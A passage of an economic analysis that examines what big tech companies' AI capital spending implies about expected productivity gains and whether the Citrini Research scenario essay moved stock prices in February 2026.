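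Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out, and that a quarter of all equipment wears out each year. The companies then owned equipment worth 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
2. In the model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If AI productivity is multiplied by *k*, the companies want equipment worth 620*k*.
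3. Between 2024 and 2027, they must therefore buy the additional equipment and replace what wears out. The total cost is 620 × (0.25 + *k* − 1 + 0.75*k*).
4. Their actual and expected spending over those years is $2,452 billion, which gives *k* ≈ 2.7.

By itself, this 2.7-fold increase in productivity would make the economy about 5% bigger by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would be a large effect for five companies' spending, but far short of the 30% yearly growth that Chow and his co-authors used for transformative AI.

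Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold increase in 2029, and again in 2030. One more increase would make the economy about 20% bigger than it would have been without AI, and two would make it 58% bigger. The probability-weighted average of the three outcomes is 26%. The spending data imply only the first 5%, and the remaining four fifths or so comes from the two possible increases. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating it from investment.

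They defend this choice partly with a Metaculus forecast, which they say gave a median AGI date of about 2028 in March 2026. But a copy of the page from 15 March shows September 2032 for the question they cite, so they may have used the easier "weakly general" question. Either way, anyone who combines their growth estimates with the Metaculus median would partly count the same forecast twice.

The 2.7 also depends on spending that hasn't happened yet. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion comes from the 2026 forecasts and the 2027 estimate. If spending stayed at $755 billion in 2027, the same formula would give about 2.4.

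Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong. Companies built far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and a race in which the winner takes most of the market can make every company spend as if it will win. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it would be the only survivor. The required increase in productivity ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. So even a company that expects to win needs AI to become much more productive, and they can't all win.

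Capital spending has an advantage over public forecasts because managers know how much computing power customers have agreed to buy, and some have seen unreleased models. They also lose money if they are wrong, although they may be spending mostly to avoid falling behind. Their decisions are therefore good evidence that they expect demand for AI to grow quickly over the next few years, but that could happen whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045.

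Treasury yields might not reflect optimism about AI at all. In the model, the safe interest rate rises by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on how large the AI sector becomes, but safer government debt might lower yields by about as much, 0.2 to 0.4 points.

### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a memo from an imagined June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%, and well-paid people are failing to repay their mortgages. The introduction, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls this "a scenario, not a prediction". The essay was an argument about what might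 follow from AI progress rather than a report of new facts.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". But a lot of other news came out around the same time. The table combines figures from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026).

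| What fell on 23 February | Change | Other news that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | President Trump had raised a global tariff from 10% to 15% on Saturday |
| IBM | −13.1% | News that Anthropic's Claude could help modernise software in the old programming language COBOL |
| CrowdStrike (security software) | −9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| American Express | −7.2% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes |
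| Blue Owl Capital (lends to software companies) | −3.4% | Limits on withdrawals that it had announced the week before |
| 10-year Treasury yield | −0.05 points | Tariffs, and a Federal Reserve governor's hint that a rate cut was possible |

Choe attributed the day's losses to tariffs and fear of AI competition and didn't mention the essay. The fall in American Express's stock is the best evidence that the essay affected prices, because the essay centered on the idea that layoffs would hurt well-paid consumers, and no other news that day was as directly relevant to card companies. The essay wasn't the only possible cause, though. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers about AI in another essay, which got 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026).

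Investors were already selling companies that AI might hurt before Citrini published its essay. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 fell by 1.6% and the software company AppLovin lost nearly a fifth of its value, as Choe reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). The market fell less on the day after the essay.

The timing on Monday is also ambiguous. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, notes that share futures had fallen overnight but that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and rose briefly before it dropped. If every investor had read and understood the essay on Sunday, the opening price should have reflected it, but it may have taken until later on Monday for enough of them to read it. The essay probably contributed to the falls in the shares of card companies and lenders, but these figures can't show by how much. A proper test would compare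 minute-by-minute share prices of the companies it discussed with those of others equally exposed to tariffs and AI.

If the essay did move prices, there are several possible reasons, and each has different implications for how informative prices are:

- **It contained useful reasoning.** Working out how layoffs could spread from software companies to mortgage lenders takes effort, even if every fact is public. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, this is part of what research can discover. The essay made that part free, so prices should have moved and stayed where they were.
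- **It told traders what others were worried about.** A trader who thinks the scenario is silly may still sell if many other people are about to. The price then reflects beliefs about other traders, and it can reverse when their attention moves on.
- **It created noise.** People may have sold because the story was vivid. Better-informed traders would then have had a reason to buy, and prices should have recovered within days or weeks.

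Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon published a reply that also used public data. The firm noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would need vastly more computing power, whose rising cost would at some point make people cheaper than AI. If investors found this convincing, the shares should have recovered relative to those of similar companies. If they didn't, that would favour the explanation that the essay contained useful reasoning, although later AI releases and company results would make the comparison difficult.

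The essay also shows why good news about AI progress could lower bond yields. In its story, AI works extremely well and most people become poorer, so anyone who took it seriously would want to own safe bonds. The 10-year yield fell 0.05 percentage points that day, about half as much as the largest average falls around a model release, but tariffs and the Federal Reserve could easily explain a change that small.

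A price move after an essay becomes popular doesn't by itself show that the essay contained new information. But if investors had overlooked something that anyone could have worked out from public facts, prices were not efficient in the semi-strong sense, and someone who studied those facts carefully could have made money before the essay came out. Forecasters on a platform could add information in the same way, by analyzing public evidence that traders have not yet examined.
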